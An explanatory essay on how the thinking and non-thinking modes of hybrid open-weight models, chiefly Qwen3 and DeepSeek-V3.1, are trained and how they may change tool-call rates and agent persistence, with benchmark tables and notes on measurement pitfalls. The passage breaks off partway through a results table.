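# Thinking and non-thinking modes as switches for agentic behaviour in open-weight models

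## What a hybrid model is and how a disposition to act can be measured

A hybrid model is a language model with one set of weights trained to answer in two ways. In thinking mode, it writes out a chain of reasoning between a pair of tags before it answers. In non-thinking mode, it answers directly. Two early examples, both released by Chinese companies in 2025, are Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3.1. In both, a few tokens in the prompt select the mode. Later models often offer finer control. In *HRBench*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between an on/off switch, named levels of effort, as in OpenAI's gpt-oss, and a numeric cap on reasoning tokens, as in ByteDance's Seed-OSS.

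These controls let a user trade the quality of an answer against the computation needed to produce it. People also run the same models as agents, which search the web, edit files and execute commands. There, the switch might also change how readily the model calls a tool, which tool it calls, and how long it works before it stops.

### How a text predictor comes to act

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. Software picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Hugging Face's software guide *Chat templates* points out that chat models, too, only continue a sequence.

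The weights are the numbers inside the model that determine those probabilities. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes them. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, edit its prompt token by token, retrain it, or record its internal activity. With a closed model, outsiders can study only what the provider's interface exposes.

Developers first train a base model to predict a huge body of text, then shape its behaviour in post-training. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on example conversations, adjusting the weights to make each token of the desired reply more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, a reward function scores them (for example, by whether code passes its tests), and training then makes the higher-scoring attempts more probable. Distillation trains the model on the outputs of another, usually stronger,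 model. Any of these methods can instil habits of tool use that nobody chose. For example, fine-tuning teaches the model to call tools about as often as the examples do, and a reward for finished tasks favours any habit that helps finish them.

A chat template is the fixed text format that turns a conversation into one token sequence. The conversation is a list of messages, each with a role such as "user" or "assistant", and Hugging Face's *Getting Started with Chat Templates for Text LLMs* notes that different models expect different formats. The template also includes the list of available tools, which Hugging Face's *Tool use* defines as functions that the user supplies and the model can choose to call. The thinking mode is usually set through the template too. For Qwen3, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a template that can open the reply with an empty think block, so that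 the model starts generating after the place where its reasoning would go.

In an agent, software called a scaffold runs the model in a loop. The scaffold sends the model the rendered sequence and reads the output. If the output contains a tool call (structured text that names a function and its arguments), the scaffold runs the function, appends the result and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the scaffold reaches a limit.

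Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, write this loop in symbols. Let x be the context at some turn: the task plus all earlier reasoning, actions and results. The model either samples reasoning r and then an action a that depends on both x and r, or it samples a from x alone. *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models*, a 2025 paper on training such models, *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* (2025), treats the mode m as a condition on the distribution of answers. With actions in place of answers, the object of interest is

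P(action | context, m)

where the weights are the same for both values of m. An action can be a tool call, a question to the user or a final answer. In thinking mode the expression expands into a sum over all the reasoning the model might have written:

P(a | x, think) = Σ_r P(r | x, think) · P(a | x, r, think)

The expansion shows that the switch can affect the action through the reasoning text and through the mode tokens themselves. Reasoning that expresses uncertainty about a date, for example, makes a search more probable. If the fine-tuning examples with an empty think block rarely contained tool calls, an empty block will also make a call less probable, apart from any effect of the missing reasoning. Running the model in both modes measures the two effects together. Separating them requires an intervention, such as pasting reasoning written in one mode into the context of the other.

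### Format, ability and disposition

The claim that the two modes behave differently can mean that they differ in output format, in ability, or in disposition to act, and each of these differences needs its own evidence.

Format can be measured from the text alone, by its length, the presence of tags, and the number of phrases such as "wait" that mark second thoughts. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports an experiment with three models trained from one base, each on 80,000 examples. The hybrid's non-thinking answers were substantially longer than those of the model trained only on direct answers. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports that the non-thinking answers of released hybrid models still contain reflective phrases. Both findings are examples of mode leakage, which means that the non-thinking setting does not fully turn thinking off. They are weak evidence about action, though,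 because an answer to a maths problem can be long without involving any decision about a tool.

The natural way to test whether a model is more capable in one mode is to compare success rates, using the same weights on the same tasks. Ning and colleagues do this with identical decoding settings. On agent tasks, a difference in success rate is hard to interpret, because the model may score higher in one mode by calling tools more often, writing better arguments for the same calls, or making better use of the results.

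Disposition is what Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, call propensity: a capability is what a system can do, a propensity what it tends to do. An earlier paper by an overlapping group makes the difference formal. In the standard model of test results, the probability of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the ability of the test-taker, b the difficulty of the item, a the steepness of the curve and σ the S-shaped logistic function. More ability never hurts. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, let θ stand for a propensity instead and multiply in a second, falling curve:

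P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − b_low)) · σ(a(b_high − θ))

Success is plausibly highest when a model is moderately ready to call tools, since a model that never searches will guess and one that always searches wastes money and picks up irrelevant information. A score alone therefore can't show a model's disposition to act, because two modes with the same poor score may differ, with one calling tools too rarely and the other too often.

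The modes would show different dispositions if the model called tools, asked questions or stopped at different rates in each mode, under the same circumstances and on tasks it can do in both. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues made their test items easy for this reason. The difference should also persist when the prompt is reworded or the tool list or scaffold is changed, because a disposition is a stable tendency and a single benchmark run cannot show stability.

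A model may call tools less often in thinking mode because it needs them less, even if its disposition to call them is unchanged. Suppose reasoning lets a model multiply two long numbers correctly when it would fail by answering directly. It may then call a calculator less often in thinking mode while following the same rule in both modes, "call when you would otherwise fail". Researchers therefore have to establish the need for a tool separately in each mode.

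### Counting tool calls

Tool-call rate has two common definitions: the share of tasks (or turns) with at least one call, and the mean number of calls per task. The two measures can diverge. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted 864 calls by Qwen3-1.7B on 750 easy tasks, a mean of 1.15 per task. The share of tasks with at least one call can't be calculated from that total alone.

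Judging a model's tool calls requires a label for each task. Sun and colleagues make the model answer without tools and mark the task "tool needed" if it fails. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, run each task three times: with no tool, with a compulsory call, and with the choice left to the model. The first run shows whether the task needs a tool. Comparing the second run with the first shows how much the tool helps or hurts on that task.

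The rate by itself is misleading, as an invented example shows. Two modes of one model attempt the same 100 tasks, 60 of which need a tool.

| Invented figures | Mode A | Mode B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls on the 60 tasks that need a tool | 58 | 40 |
| Calls on the 40 tasks that do not | 25 | 2 |
| Tool-call rate (share of tasks with a call) | 83% | 42% |
| Needed calls missed | 2 | 20 |
| Right decisions out of 100 | 73 | 78 |

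Mode A calls a tool about twice as often as mode B but is right less often about whether to call one. Mode B's calls also depend more on whether the task needs a tool. It calls on 67% of the tasks that need one and 5% of those that do not, a gap of 62 points, compared with 97% and 62.5% for mode A, a gap of 34. Mode B misses 18 more needed calls and makes 23 fewer needless ones, so mode A is the better choice if a missed call does more than 23/18, or about 1.3 times, as much harm as a needless one. This is easily the case when a search uses few resources and an error does serious harm.

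Real models show both halves of the problem. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B a web search tool and 500 requests to describe some entity. It searched on 56% of them, close to the 51% that would have been best in hindsight, but many of its individual choices were wrong, and it scored 0.80 against 0.88 for the hindsight policy. The 0.88 is a generous ceiling because the hindsight policy always takes the better of two noisy outcomes. A second paper with the main title *To Call or Not to Call*, by Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), found the mode A pattern in six models from three families: high accuracy when a call was right, much lower accuracy when it was not, and 55% to 70% overall. In one case, a user's Spotify request lacked a song name and a device, and the model called the tool when it should have asked for them.

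### Measuring persistence

Persistence is how long a model keeps working on a task before it stops. It can be measured in steps (one model output plus the tool run it triggers), turns or tokens. The choice of unit affects comparisons between modes, because a thinking mode can use more tokens in fewer steps.

As a second invented example, suppose every step ends the run with the same probability q. The chance that a run lasts exactly n steps is then (1 − q)^(n−1) · q, and the expected length is 1/q. Runs average 20 steps in a mode with q = 0.05 and 50 steps in a second mode with q = 0.02. A difference of three percentage points, too small to notice at any one step, makes the average run two and a half times as long. If the scaffold stops every run at 50 steps, the averages fall to 18.5 and 31.8, and the limit cuts off 8% of the first mode's runs and 36% of the second's. Reporting only the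 mean length under a cap therefore understates the difference between the modes.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, earlier applied the idea of a constant rate to failure. He suggested that an agent may have a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task, which would give it a half-life. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a curve of success against task length cannot establish whether the rate stays constant during a task, because a mixture of tasks with different constant rates produces the same curve as a rate that falls during the task. Pooling stopping times from easy and hard tasks creates the same problem.

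For stopping, the constant rate is only a baseline for comparison, because the chance of stopping jumps right after an agent submits work for grading. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 665 runs by seven models on research-engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. In 65.6% of runs the agent stopped by its own choice, at a median of 32% of the time allowed, and it tended to do so right after such a submission.

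A long run, like a high call rate, is not good in itself. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version. The lag is S − F, where F is the first step at which the code passes and S is the last step of the run. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from Python projects, Qwen3-Coder's successful runs had a median F of 30 and a median S of 48. For another open model, Laguna-XS.2, the medians were 38 and 95. Most of Laguna's extra steps compared with Qwen3-Coder came after the bug was fixed. The comparison is rough because the models solved different sets of tasks and Laguna was allowed 250 steps, while Qwen3-Coder was allowed 100. Some checking after a fix is sensible because the agent cannot see the hidden tests. But across the models and benchmarks in the study, between 1% and 8%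 of the runs that reached a correct fix later broke it and ended unsolved.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted faults in the working environment of coding agents, such as a source folder the agent had no permission to change. An agent that gives up at the first error and one that uses up its whole budget both fail, and the number of steps is not enough to determine which of them misjudged the situation. The study therefore marks the step in each run at which the agent has seen enough to conclude that it cannot proceed without outside help. On tasks with such a barrier, 98.6% of runs reached that step, but 33.5% still continued until the budget ran out.

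### What else can differ between the modes

Even if an experimenter accurately counts calls and steps in both modes, several factors besides the mode could explain a difference between the counts.

The token budget is the most mundane of these. Wu and colleagues capped each output at 512 tokens. A model that reasons first may hit such a cap before it reaches its tool call, so the log records no call for that task. A cap that is harmless in non-thinking mode can therefore severely affect results in thinking mode. On the five maths, science and code benchmarks of Ning and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B averaged about 16,400 tokens per answer with thinking and 5,500 without.

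Reasoning also takes up context. If the template keeps it, the model reads a longer sequence at every later step, and length alone can lower accuracy. Zhao asked two open reasoning models to carry out a chain of steps and then a chain twice as long, and accuracy on the shared first steps fell in all four experiments. The longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop. If a model in thinking mode starts to fail at step 30, the length of the text it has already produced may be the cause.

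Sampling settings can exaggerate or hide differences between the two modes. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token. If a single token decides whether the model calls a tool, a mode with a 51% probability of calling it will always do so and a mode with a 49% probability never will, while modes at 55% and 95% will look identical. Running each task several times at a moderate temperature, with the same settings in both modes, measures the tendency more accurately.

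The scaffold can matter more than any of these. When Chen and colleagues added a tool that let the agent hand the task to a human, the share of runs that exhausted their budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. Almost nothing changed for Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used the tool. Persistence measured under one scaffold is therefore a property of the model and scaffold together. When a developer gives each mode different tools, as DeepSeek did with V3.1, comparing the modes also means comparing the sets of tools.

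Training data is the hardest difference between the modes to control for, because no run-time setting can equalise it. *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* uses maths, code and science questions with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as thinking examples, and simple queries from real chat logs as non-thinking examples. A model trained this way could act differently in its two modes simply because one was trained on harder problems. The cause doesn't matter to a user choosing a mode, but testing whether reasoning itself makes a model more inclined to act requires a model trained on the same tasks in both modes.

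## How Qwen3 was trained to hold two modes

According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Alibaba's Qwen team first trained Qwen3 to reason at length about problems with checkable answers, then used a wider mix of tasks to teach it to answer directly. The April 2025 release consisted of eight models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. Only the two flagships, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, went through all four stages of post-training. The six smaller models learned both modes by imitating the flagships.

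### Two stages of reasoning without tools

The first stage, which the team calls a long chain-of-thought cold start, is supervised fine-tuning on a modest number of worked solutions. The team collected problems in maths, code, logic and science, each with a verified answer or a set of tests. It used an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to filter out problems whose answers would be hard to verify or that the older model could solve without step-by-step reasoning. Qwen's earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B, then generated several solutions to each remaining problem. The team discarded solutions that ended in a wrong answer, repeated themselves, showed signs of guessing, or reached a conclusion at odds with their reasoning. It kept this stage short so that Qwen3 would learn the pattern of reasoning and still have room to improve by trial and error.

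The next stage trained the model by trial and error, using reinforcement learning (RL) on 3,995 problems, each paired with an automatic check of the answer. The team chose problems that were as hard as possible but still within the model's reach, and excluded any used in the cold start. The training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Over 170 training steps, the larger flagship's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 70.1 to 85.1.

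The team does not describe any tool use in these two stages. After them, Qwen3-32B scored 69.0 on BFCL v3, the third version of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model produces the right function calls. Its final score in thinking mode was 70.3, so it had nearly all of its measured skill on this test before the team began what it describes as agent training. That skill probably came from pre-training on 36 trillion tokens, which included code and synthetic data, but the team does not say where it came from.

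### Fusing the modes

After the first two stages, the flagship Qwen3 models always reasoned before answering. In the third stage, called thinking mode fusion, the team fine-tuned them on a mixture of thinking and non-thinking examples.

The team generated the thinking examples by running the model itself on the cold-start problems and keeping only acceptable solutions, a procedure known as rejection sampling. They wanted to add a non-thinking mode without damaging the reasoning they had just trained, and training a model on its own good answers should change it little.

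The non-thinking examples covered coding, mathematics, instruction following, multilingual tasks, creative writing, question answering and role-playing. The team added extra translation tasks to help with languages that have little training data, and used automatically generated checklists to assess answer quality. The Qwen3 Technical Report does not state where these answers came from or how many examples of each kind there were. Its list of tasks does not include tool use, but the list may be incomplete.

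This choice of data associates each mode with different kinds of task. In the fusion data, reasoning came before the answers to hard problems with checkable solutions, because the team had already removed the easy ones. The empty think block came before the answers to a much broader range of requests, from maths to role-play. This association alone could make the model less likely to call tools after an empty block, but the team reports no experiment that tests this.

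### Flags, the empty block and the budget

The team marked the training examples with a flag, /think or /no_think, in the user's message or the system message (the instructions that open a conversation). It also kept an empty think block at the start of every non-thinking reply, so that replies in both modes have the same format. Developers can use this block to switch reasoning off, and Qwen's guide to the models documents a template setting for doing so, enable_thinking=False. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes how the setting places the empty block at the start of the assistant's turn.

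| | Thinking mode (default) | Non-thinking mode, by flag | Non-thinking mode, by setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the user's message | /think, or no flag | /no_think | no flag needed |
| End of the prompt | marker that opens the assistant's turn | the same marker | the same marker, then an empty think block |
| Start of the model's output | think block with reasoning in it | empty think block | the answer or a tool call |

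The task, the tool list and the weights can be identical in all three columns. The two ways of turning reasoning off differ in reliability. After a /no_think flag, the model has to generate the empty block itself, a learned response that can fail. With the setting, the block is already in place when the model starts, and Qwen states that this strictly prevents thinking content. Mode leakage into the visible answer remains possible. An experiment that relies on the flag therefore mixes the effect of the mode with occasional failures to switch, unless the experimenter checks every output for an empty block.

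Qwen3 thinks by default because the team included thinking examples with no flag in its training data. For longer conversations, the team inserted several /think and /no_think flags at random into the user's messages and trained the model to follow the most recent one. In an agent run, the user may write only once, at the start, so a single flag has to stay in effect through dozens of tool results. The team describes its flag training in terms of dialogues and does not mention such runs.

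The team measured how reliably the model followed the flags with ThinkFollow, an in-house test made of dialogues with randomly placed flags. Qwen3-32B scored 88.7 after fusion and 98.9 after the final stage. If the score is the percentage of correct switches, failures fell from about one in nine to about one in ninety. The score combines switches in both directions, so it doesn't show whether the model more often reasoned when it should have answered directly or the reverse.

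Qwen3 also supports a thinking budget, which limits the length of its reasoning. At the limit, the software interrupts the reasoning, inserts a sentence about the user's limited time and the need to give the solution now, and closes the think block. The model then answers from its partial reasoning. The team did not train it to do this and regards the ability as a by-product of fusion. On four benchmarks in maths, coding and science, scores rose smoothly as the budget grew.

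The wording of the inserted sentence could matter for an agent, because it prompts the model to give a solution when the right next step may be another search. A tight budget might then make the model stop early as well as think less. The team's four benchmarks include no agent task that would show whether this happens.

### Where agent training comes in

The team trained Qwen3 on agent tasks in the fourth stage, general RL. This stage rewarded the model on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions, matching human preferences and using tools. The rewards came from fixed rules, a model that compared the output with a reference answer, or a reward model trained on human preferences. In the agent tasks, Qwen3 went through complete multi-turn interactions and received real results from the environment. The team said it wanted correct tool calls and more stable performance over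 long sequences of decisions.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* does not specify which mode these agent tasks ran in. General RL as a whole must have used both modes, since some of its rewards were for obeying the /think and /no_think flags, but the agent episodes could have been all thinking, all non-thinking or a mixture. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), the technical report on another hybrid model, is more specific and lists thinking mode fusion among the strategies used in that model's agent RL.

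The Qwen team also does not disclose whether the reward penalised unnecessary tool calls or how many steps an episode could last. A penalty would lower the tool-call rate, and a short limit would favour a model that finishes quickly. Without these details, nobody outside Alibaba can predict from the training recipe which mode should call more tools or keep working longer.

Thinking mode, unlike non-thinking mode, also relies on the scaffold to preserve the model's earlier reasoning. In 2025 Qwen warned that SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for serving models, dropped the reasoning from earlier messages when they processed requests, which it said could harm multi-step tool use because the model needs that reasoning at later steps. A comparison run through such software would put only thinking mode at a disadvantage.

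### How the smaller models got both modes

For the six smaller models, the team replaced the four stages with two-phase distillation. It first fine-tuned each model on answers that larger teacher models had generated in both modes. This taught the smaller models basic reasoning and how to use the flags.

In the second phase, called on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers in one mode or the other, and training moved its token probabilities towards those of a flagship. For a prompt x in mode m and a student's answer y, the quantity to minimise has the form

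Σ_t D( P_student(next token | x, m, y_<t), P_teacher(next token | x, m, y_<t) )

where y_<t is the part of the answer before position t, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree. The student thus gets a correction at every token it writes, instead of a single reward at the end.

On-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours to bring a partly trained Qwen3-8B to 74.4 on AIME 2024, while RL from the same starting point took 17,920 and reached 67.6. That comparison used only maths and code, and the team does not say whether other distillation prompts included tools. If they did, the student learned the teacher's probability of starting a tool call separately for each mode. This matters because many experiments use the small Qwen3 models, which are easy to run. If Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B show the same difference between modes, the smaller model may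 have inherited it through distillation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separately trained models.

### Tool-use scores by stage and by mode

The team tracked Qwen3-32B through the last three training stages. Its tests included BFCL v3 and an in-house test called ToolUse, which gives a combined score for recognising the user's intent, using the right format and filling in the right parameters.

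| Qwen3-32B | After reasoning RL | After fusion | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v3, thinking | 69.0 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| BFCL v3, non-thinking | – | 61.5 | 63.0 |
| ToolUse, thinking | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| ToolUse, non-thinking | – | 73.2 | 86.5 |
| AIME 2024, thinking | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| AIME 2024, non-thinking | – | 28.5 | 31.0 |

After fusion, the thinking mode scored 0.6 points lower on BFCL and 7.1 points higher on ToolUse. The team gives no margins of error, and the fall on BFCL could easily be noise. The gain on ToolUse is less likely to be noise, and is somewhat surprising if the fusion data contained no tool calls. One possible explanation is that fusion made the model better at following instructions generally, including instructions about format. Its score on IFEval, which tests this ability, rose from 73.0 to 78.4 in the same stage.

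General RL raised ToolUse scores by 15.1 points in thinking mode and 13.3 in non-thinking mode, and BFCL scores by 1.9 and 1.5. These near-equal gains don't show which mode the training used, because they could have come from running agent tasks in both modes or from running them in only one and the skill carrying over.

On these tests, thinking helps far less with tool use than with competition maths problems. Thinking mode scores 50 points higher than non-thinking mode on AIME, but only 7.3 points higher on BFCL and one point lower on ToolUse.

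BFCL scores are available for all eight models.

| BFCL v3 | Thinking | Non-thinking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 70.8 | 68.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.3 | 63.0 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.1 | 58.6 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.4 | 61.5 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.1 | 60.2 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9 | 57.6 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.6 | 52.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 46.4 | 44.1 | 2.3 |

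Thinking helps every model, especially the medium-sized ones. Qwen3-4B with thinking outscores Qwen3-32B without it. The smallest models may reason too poorly to benefit much, and the largest may already get most calls right without reasoning, but this explanation is a guess based on eight pairs of numbers.

Part of the difference may come from the sampling settings, which the team varied along with the mode. It used a temperature of 0.6 in thinking mode and 0.7 in non-thinking mode, where it also narrowed the choice of candidate tokens and applied a presence penalty of 1.5, which makes any token already in the output less probable. Function calls reuse the same punctuation and parameter names, so the penalty could spoil some otherwise correct calls.

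The team did not report the number of tool calls for either test, so the scores don't show how inclined the model is to act. The intent-recognition part of ToolUse comes closest to measuring this, but the team published only the combined score.

### The split of July 2025

Qwen abandoned the hybrid design three months after the release. On 21 July 2025, it published Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an updated model that works only in non-thinking mode. A separate Thinking-2507 model followed on 25 July, and Qwen had released similar pairs at 30B and 4B by 6 August. In *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called the split a reversal of the April design.

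According to a statement quoted by Nebius (2025), a cloud company that offers the models, the Qwen team talked with the community and then decided to stop using hybrid thinking and train the two kinds of model separately "so we can get the best quality possible". The team's own figures give this reasoning some support. Over the fusion and general RL stages, Qwen3-32B's thinking-mode score fell from 83.8 to 81.4 on AIME 2024 and from 68.4 to 65.7 on the programming test LiveCodeBench. In the earlier technical report, the team suggested that training on a broader range of tasks had weakened the model on hard problems, a loss it accepted in exchange for versatility.

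The evidence that tool use suffered is much weaker, since both agent scores ended higher than they began. Qwen reports better tool use in both 2507 models, but these had new training as well as separate modes, so the improvement can't be credited to the split alone. Qwen also released a model trained for agent work that month, Qwen3-Coder. According to *Qwen3's Agentic Advance*, this programming model learned during RL to solve tasks that took several turns of tool use.

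Because of the split, only the April models are suitable for research on the switch. Instruct-2507 and Thinking-2507 have different weights, so a difference in their tool-call rates could come from anything in their training. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the Thinking-2507 version of the 4B model has no mode toggle. Qwen's template for the Thinking-2507 models inserts the opening think tag, which forces the model to reason. In August 2025, Qwen warned that the plain name "qwen3:30b-a3b" in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, led to the Thinking-2507 model, so anyone who downloaded it under that name to compare the two modes got only the thinking mode.

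### The Qwen models of 2026

Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, put both modes back in one set of weights. According to a model page on Hugging Face, the old `enable_thinking` setting can still turn thinking off. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.6 Highlights* describes the same arrangement for its successor, with thinking on by default. The separate sampling settings for each mode also remain, including the presence penalty of 1.5 in non-thinking mode.

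Qwen's agent training has grown considerably since then. In the 2025 technical report, the team said it planned to put more computation into RL for agents. In its description of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Qwen reports RL in environments with millions of agents and increasingly complex tasks. Qwen3.5-Flash, the hosted counterpart, has built-in tools, so it can behave differently from the open weights when they are given different tools.

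Unsloth's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-MTP-GGUF* explains that Qwen3.6 introduced an option to keep the reasoning from earlier messages. The option is on by default in Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose weights Alibaba released in December 2026. Keeping the earlier reasoning addresses the loss of context that Qwen warned about in 2025. It also widens the difference between the modes in long agent runs, because old reasoning now builds up in the context only in thinking mode.

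Qwen4-35B-A3B replaces the two-way switch with graded reasoning effort. Unsloth's guide to running the model locally, *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, lists the settings as xhigh, high (the default), low and off (equivalent to enable_thinking=false). TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) lists four levels in addition to off. In Qwen3, the latest flag overrode earlier ones, but in Qwen4, contradictory settings can make a request fail. Unsloth found that one common server program returns an error if a user sets the effort to off in the template options while thinking remains enabled by default.

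The Unsloth guide recommends thinking for coding and agent tasks and non-thinking for quick replies. It adds that low effort does not always save time in agent tasks, because it can lead to more failures and retries. If so, reducing the reasoning before each step could increase the number of steps, which would raise the tool-call rate even if the model had no greater tendency to use tools. The guide gives no measurements. It also says the model may skip reasoning on simple tasks even with thinking enabled, so researchers cannot assume from the setting alone that the model reasoned before a given answer.

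Alibaba's largest models have also moved towards long independent work, but outsiders can examine them less closely. When Alibaba introduced Qwen3.8-Max in August, it emphasised the model's ability to work for extended periods without human intervention (Xinhua, *Alibaba unveils latest AI model with enhanced coding, reasoning capabilities*, 2026). Its successor, Qwen4-Max, came out in November with closed weights. According to Alibaba figures reported in Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026), the average cost of a task on an internal test fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max. The saving might come from fewer steps, shorter reasoning or lower prices per token, and each would have very different implications for the model's persistence.

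### What was taught and what was learned

The Qwen3 documentation is good evidence of how the team trained the model. It shows that, in training, an empty think block preceded direct answers, the latest flag determined the mode, and the model used real tools in the last stage. The documentation is much weaker evidence of what the model learned. For example, the team reports that Qwen3 could answer from half-finished reasoning even though it was never trained to do so.

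RL can also change what a mode does while its trigger stays the same. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) continued training three small Qwen3 models with RL, entirely in non-thinking mode. In 94% of paired comparisons, the trained 8B model's answer scored as more typical of thinking than the original model's non-thinking answer. These were maths problems, but rewarding finished agent tasks could have a similar effect. If Qwen ran part of its agent training in non-thinking mode, the model may have learned to reason in plain text before a tool call, right after an empty think block.

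## DeepSeek-V3.1: different tools for different modes

Qwen3 accepts the same list of tools in both modes. DeepSeek-V3.1 officially supported general tool calls only in non-thinking mode and had a separate format for web search in thinking mode.

DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) dates the release of V3.1 to 21 August 2025. Until then, the name deepseek-chat in DeepSeek's API referred to V3, which answered directly, and deepseek-reasoner referred to R1, which always reasoned first. After the release, both names referred to V3.1, with deepseek-chat running it in non-thinking mode and deepseek-reasoner in thinking mode. DeepSeek announced the model as "our first step toward the agent era" and told developers in an email, *Important Update* (2025), that it would retire the older models.

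V3.1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained the base version of V3 on about 840 billion more tokens to extend the length of text it could handle, then post-trained it. In the model card published with the weights, DeepSeek attributes a large improvement in tool use to post-training. The card does not describe the agent tasks, the rewards or the mode used in that training. DeepSeek disclosed less than the Qwen team did, so the evidence on V3.1 comes mainly from its template, its scores and the API documents.

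### One token apart

In the model card, DeepSeek runs a short conversation through the chat template twice, once with thinking on and once with thinking off. The system message is "You are a helpful assistant". The user asks who the model is, and the model thinks "Hmm" and answers "I am DeepSeek". The user then asks "1+1=?". The two resulting prompts differ only in the last token, which is an opening think tag in thinking mode and a closing think tag in non-thinking mode.

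When V3.1's template inserts an opening tag, the model writes its reasoning, closes the block itself and then replies. The model replies at once if the template inserts a closing tag instead, so the visible reply follows a closing tag in both modes. To turn reasoning off, Qwen3's template setting inserts a complete empty block, whereas V3.1's template inserts only the closing tag.

The template also removes "Hmm" and the opening tag from the earlier turn but keeps the closing tag and "I am DeepSeek", whichever mode comes next. The prompt therefore doesn't show which mode produced an earlier reply. A researcher can take any recorded conversation, swap only its last token, and see what the same weights would do next in the other mode. In thinking mode, the researcher has to let the reasoning finish before checking for a tool call.

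Dropping old reasoning saves space in an ordinary chat but can harm an agent, as Qwen warned when serving software dropped its models' old reasoning. Suppose the model works out that a bug must be in one of three files and then opens the first. If the scaffold removes the reasoning before the next step, the model loses the list of files unless it also wrote the list in its visible reply. In non-thinking mode, everything the model writes stays in the context. This may be one reason DeepSeek kept code agents in non-thinking mode, but DeepSeek doesn't explain the choice on the model card.

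### Which tools go with which mode

For general tool calls, the template adds each tool's name, description and parameters to the system message, along with the exact format the model must use to call them. In this format, special marker tokens surround the tool's name and its arguments, which must be valid JSON, a standard text format for structured data. The model can chain several calls together. The prompt ends with the closing think tag, and according to the card, tool calls are "supported in non-thinking mode". Code agents, which edit files and run commands, are meant to use the same format and therefore the same mode.

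Search agents are the exception, because DeepSeek designed a separate format for search calls in thinking mode. This format is for complex questions that need outside or recent information. The developer supplies the search tool, and the model calls it over several turns.

Along with the weights, DeepSeek published three example transcripts, showing a code agent, a search agent, and an agent with both search and Python. In *DeepSeek 3.1*, Willison took this choice of examples as more evidence that leading labs had settled on these as the three most important kinds of agent.

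On the discussion page for DeepSeek's model, a user pointed out that the card assigns search to thinking mode, while the search transcript looked like non-thinking mode, and asked how to run a search over several turns correctly. The template could explain the discrepancy, because it removes the reasoning from earlier turns, which makes a conversation held in thinking mode look the same as one held in non-thinking mode. If that is what happened, a developer could easily misread the transcript and build the search agent in the wrong mode.

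A developer who follows DeepSeek's instructions changes the tool list and the call format along with the mode. If the search agent makes 30 calls and the code agent 60, the difference could come from the think tag, the tools or the tasks. A fair test would use the same general tool list in both modes, but DeepSeek did not support that list in thinking mode.

Even that test would not control for training data. DeepSeek probably trained general tool calls only after a closing tag, though the card does not confirm this. If so, a lower tool-call rate after an opening tag might reflect only that gap in training.

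DeepSeek has continued to pair thinking with longer searches since V3.1. In November 2026, it added web search to the API for its deepseek-flash model. According to the change log, the model searches as the question requires and answers with citations when thinking is off, and searches and reads links "over multiple reasoning steps" when thinking is on. DeepSeek's servers handle the tool calls and assemble the context, so some of this difference may come from the software around the model.

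### A results table with gaps

The model card compares both modes of V3.1 with the models they replaced, V3-0324 (March 2025) and R1-0528 (May 2025). Selected results follow. Terminal-bench tests models on command-line tasks, BrowseComp on questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and Humanity's Last Exam on difficult academic questions.

| Test | V3-0324 (never reasons) | V3.1 non-thinking | R1-0528 (always reasons) | V3.1 thinking |
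|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Code agents** | | | | |
| SWE-bench Verified | 45.4 | 66.0 | 44.6 | – |
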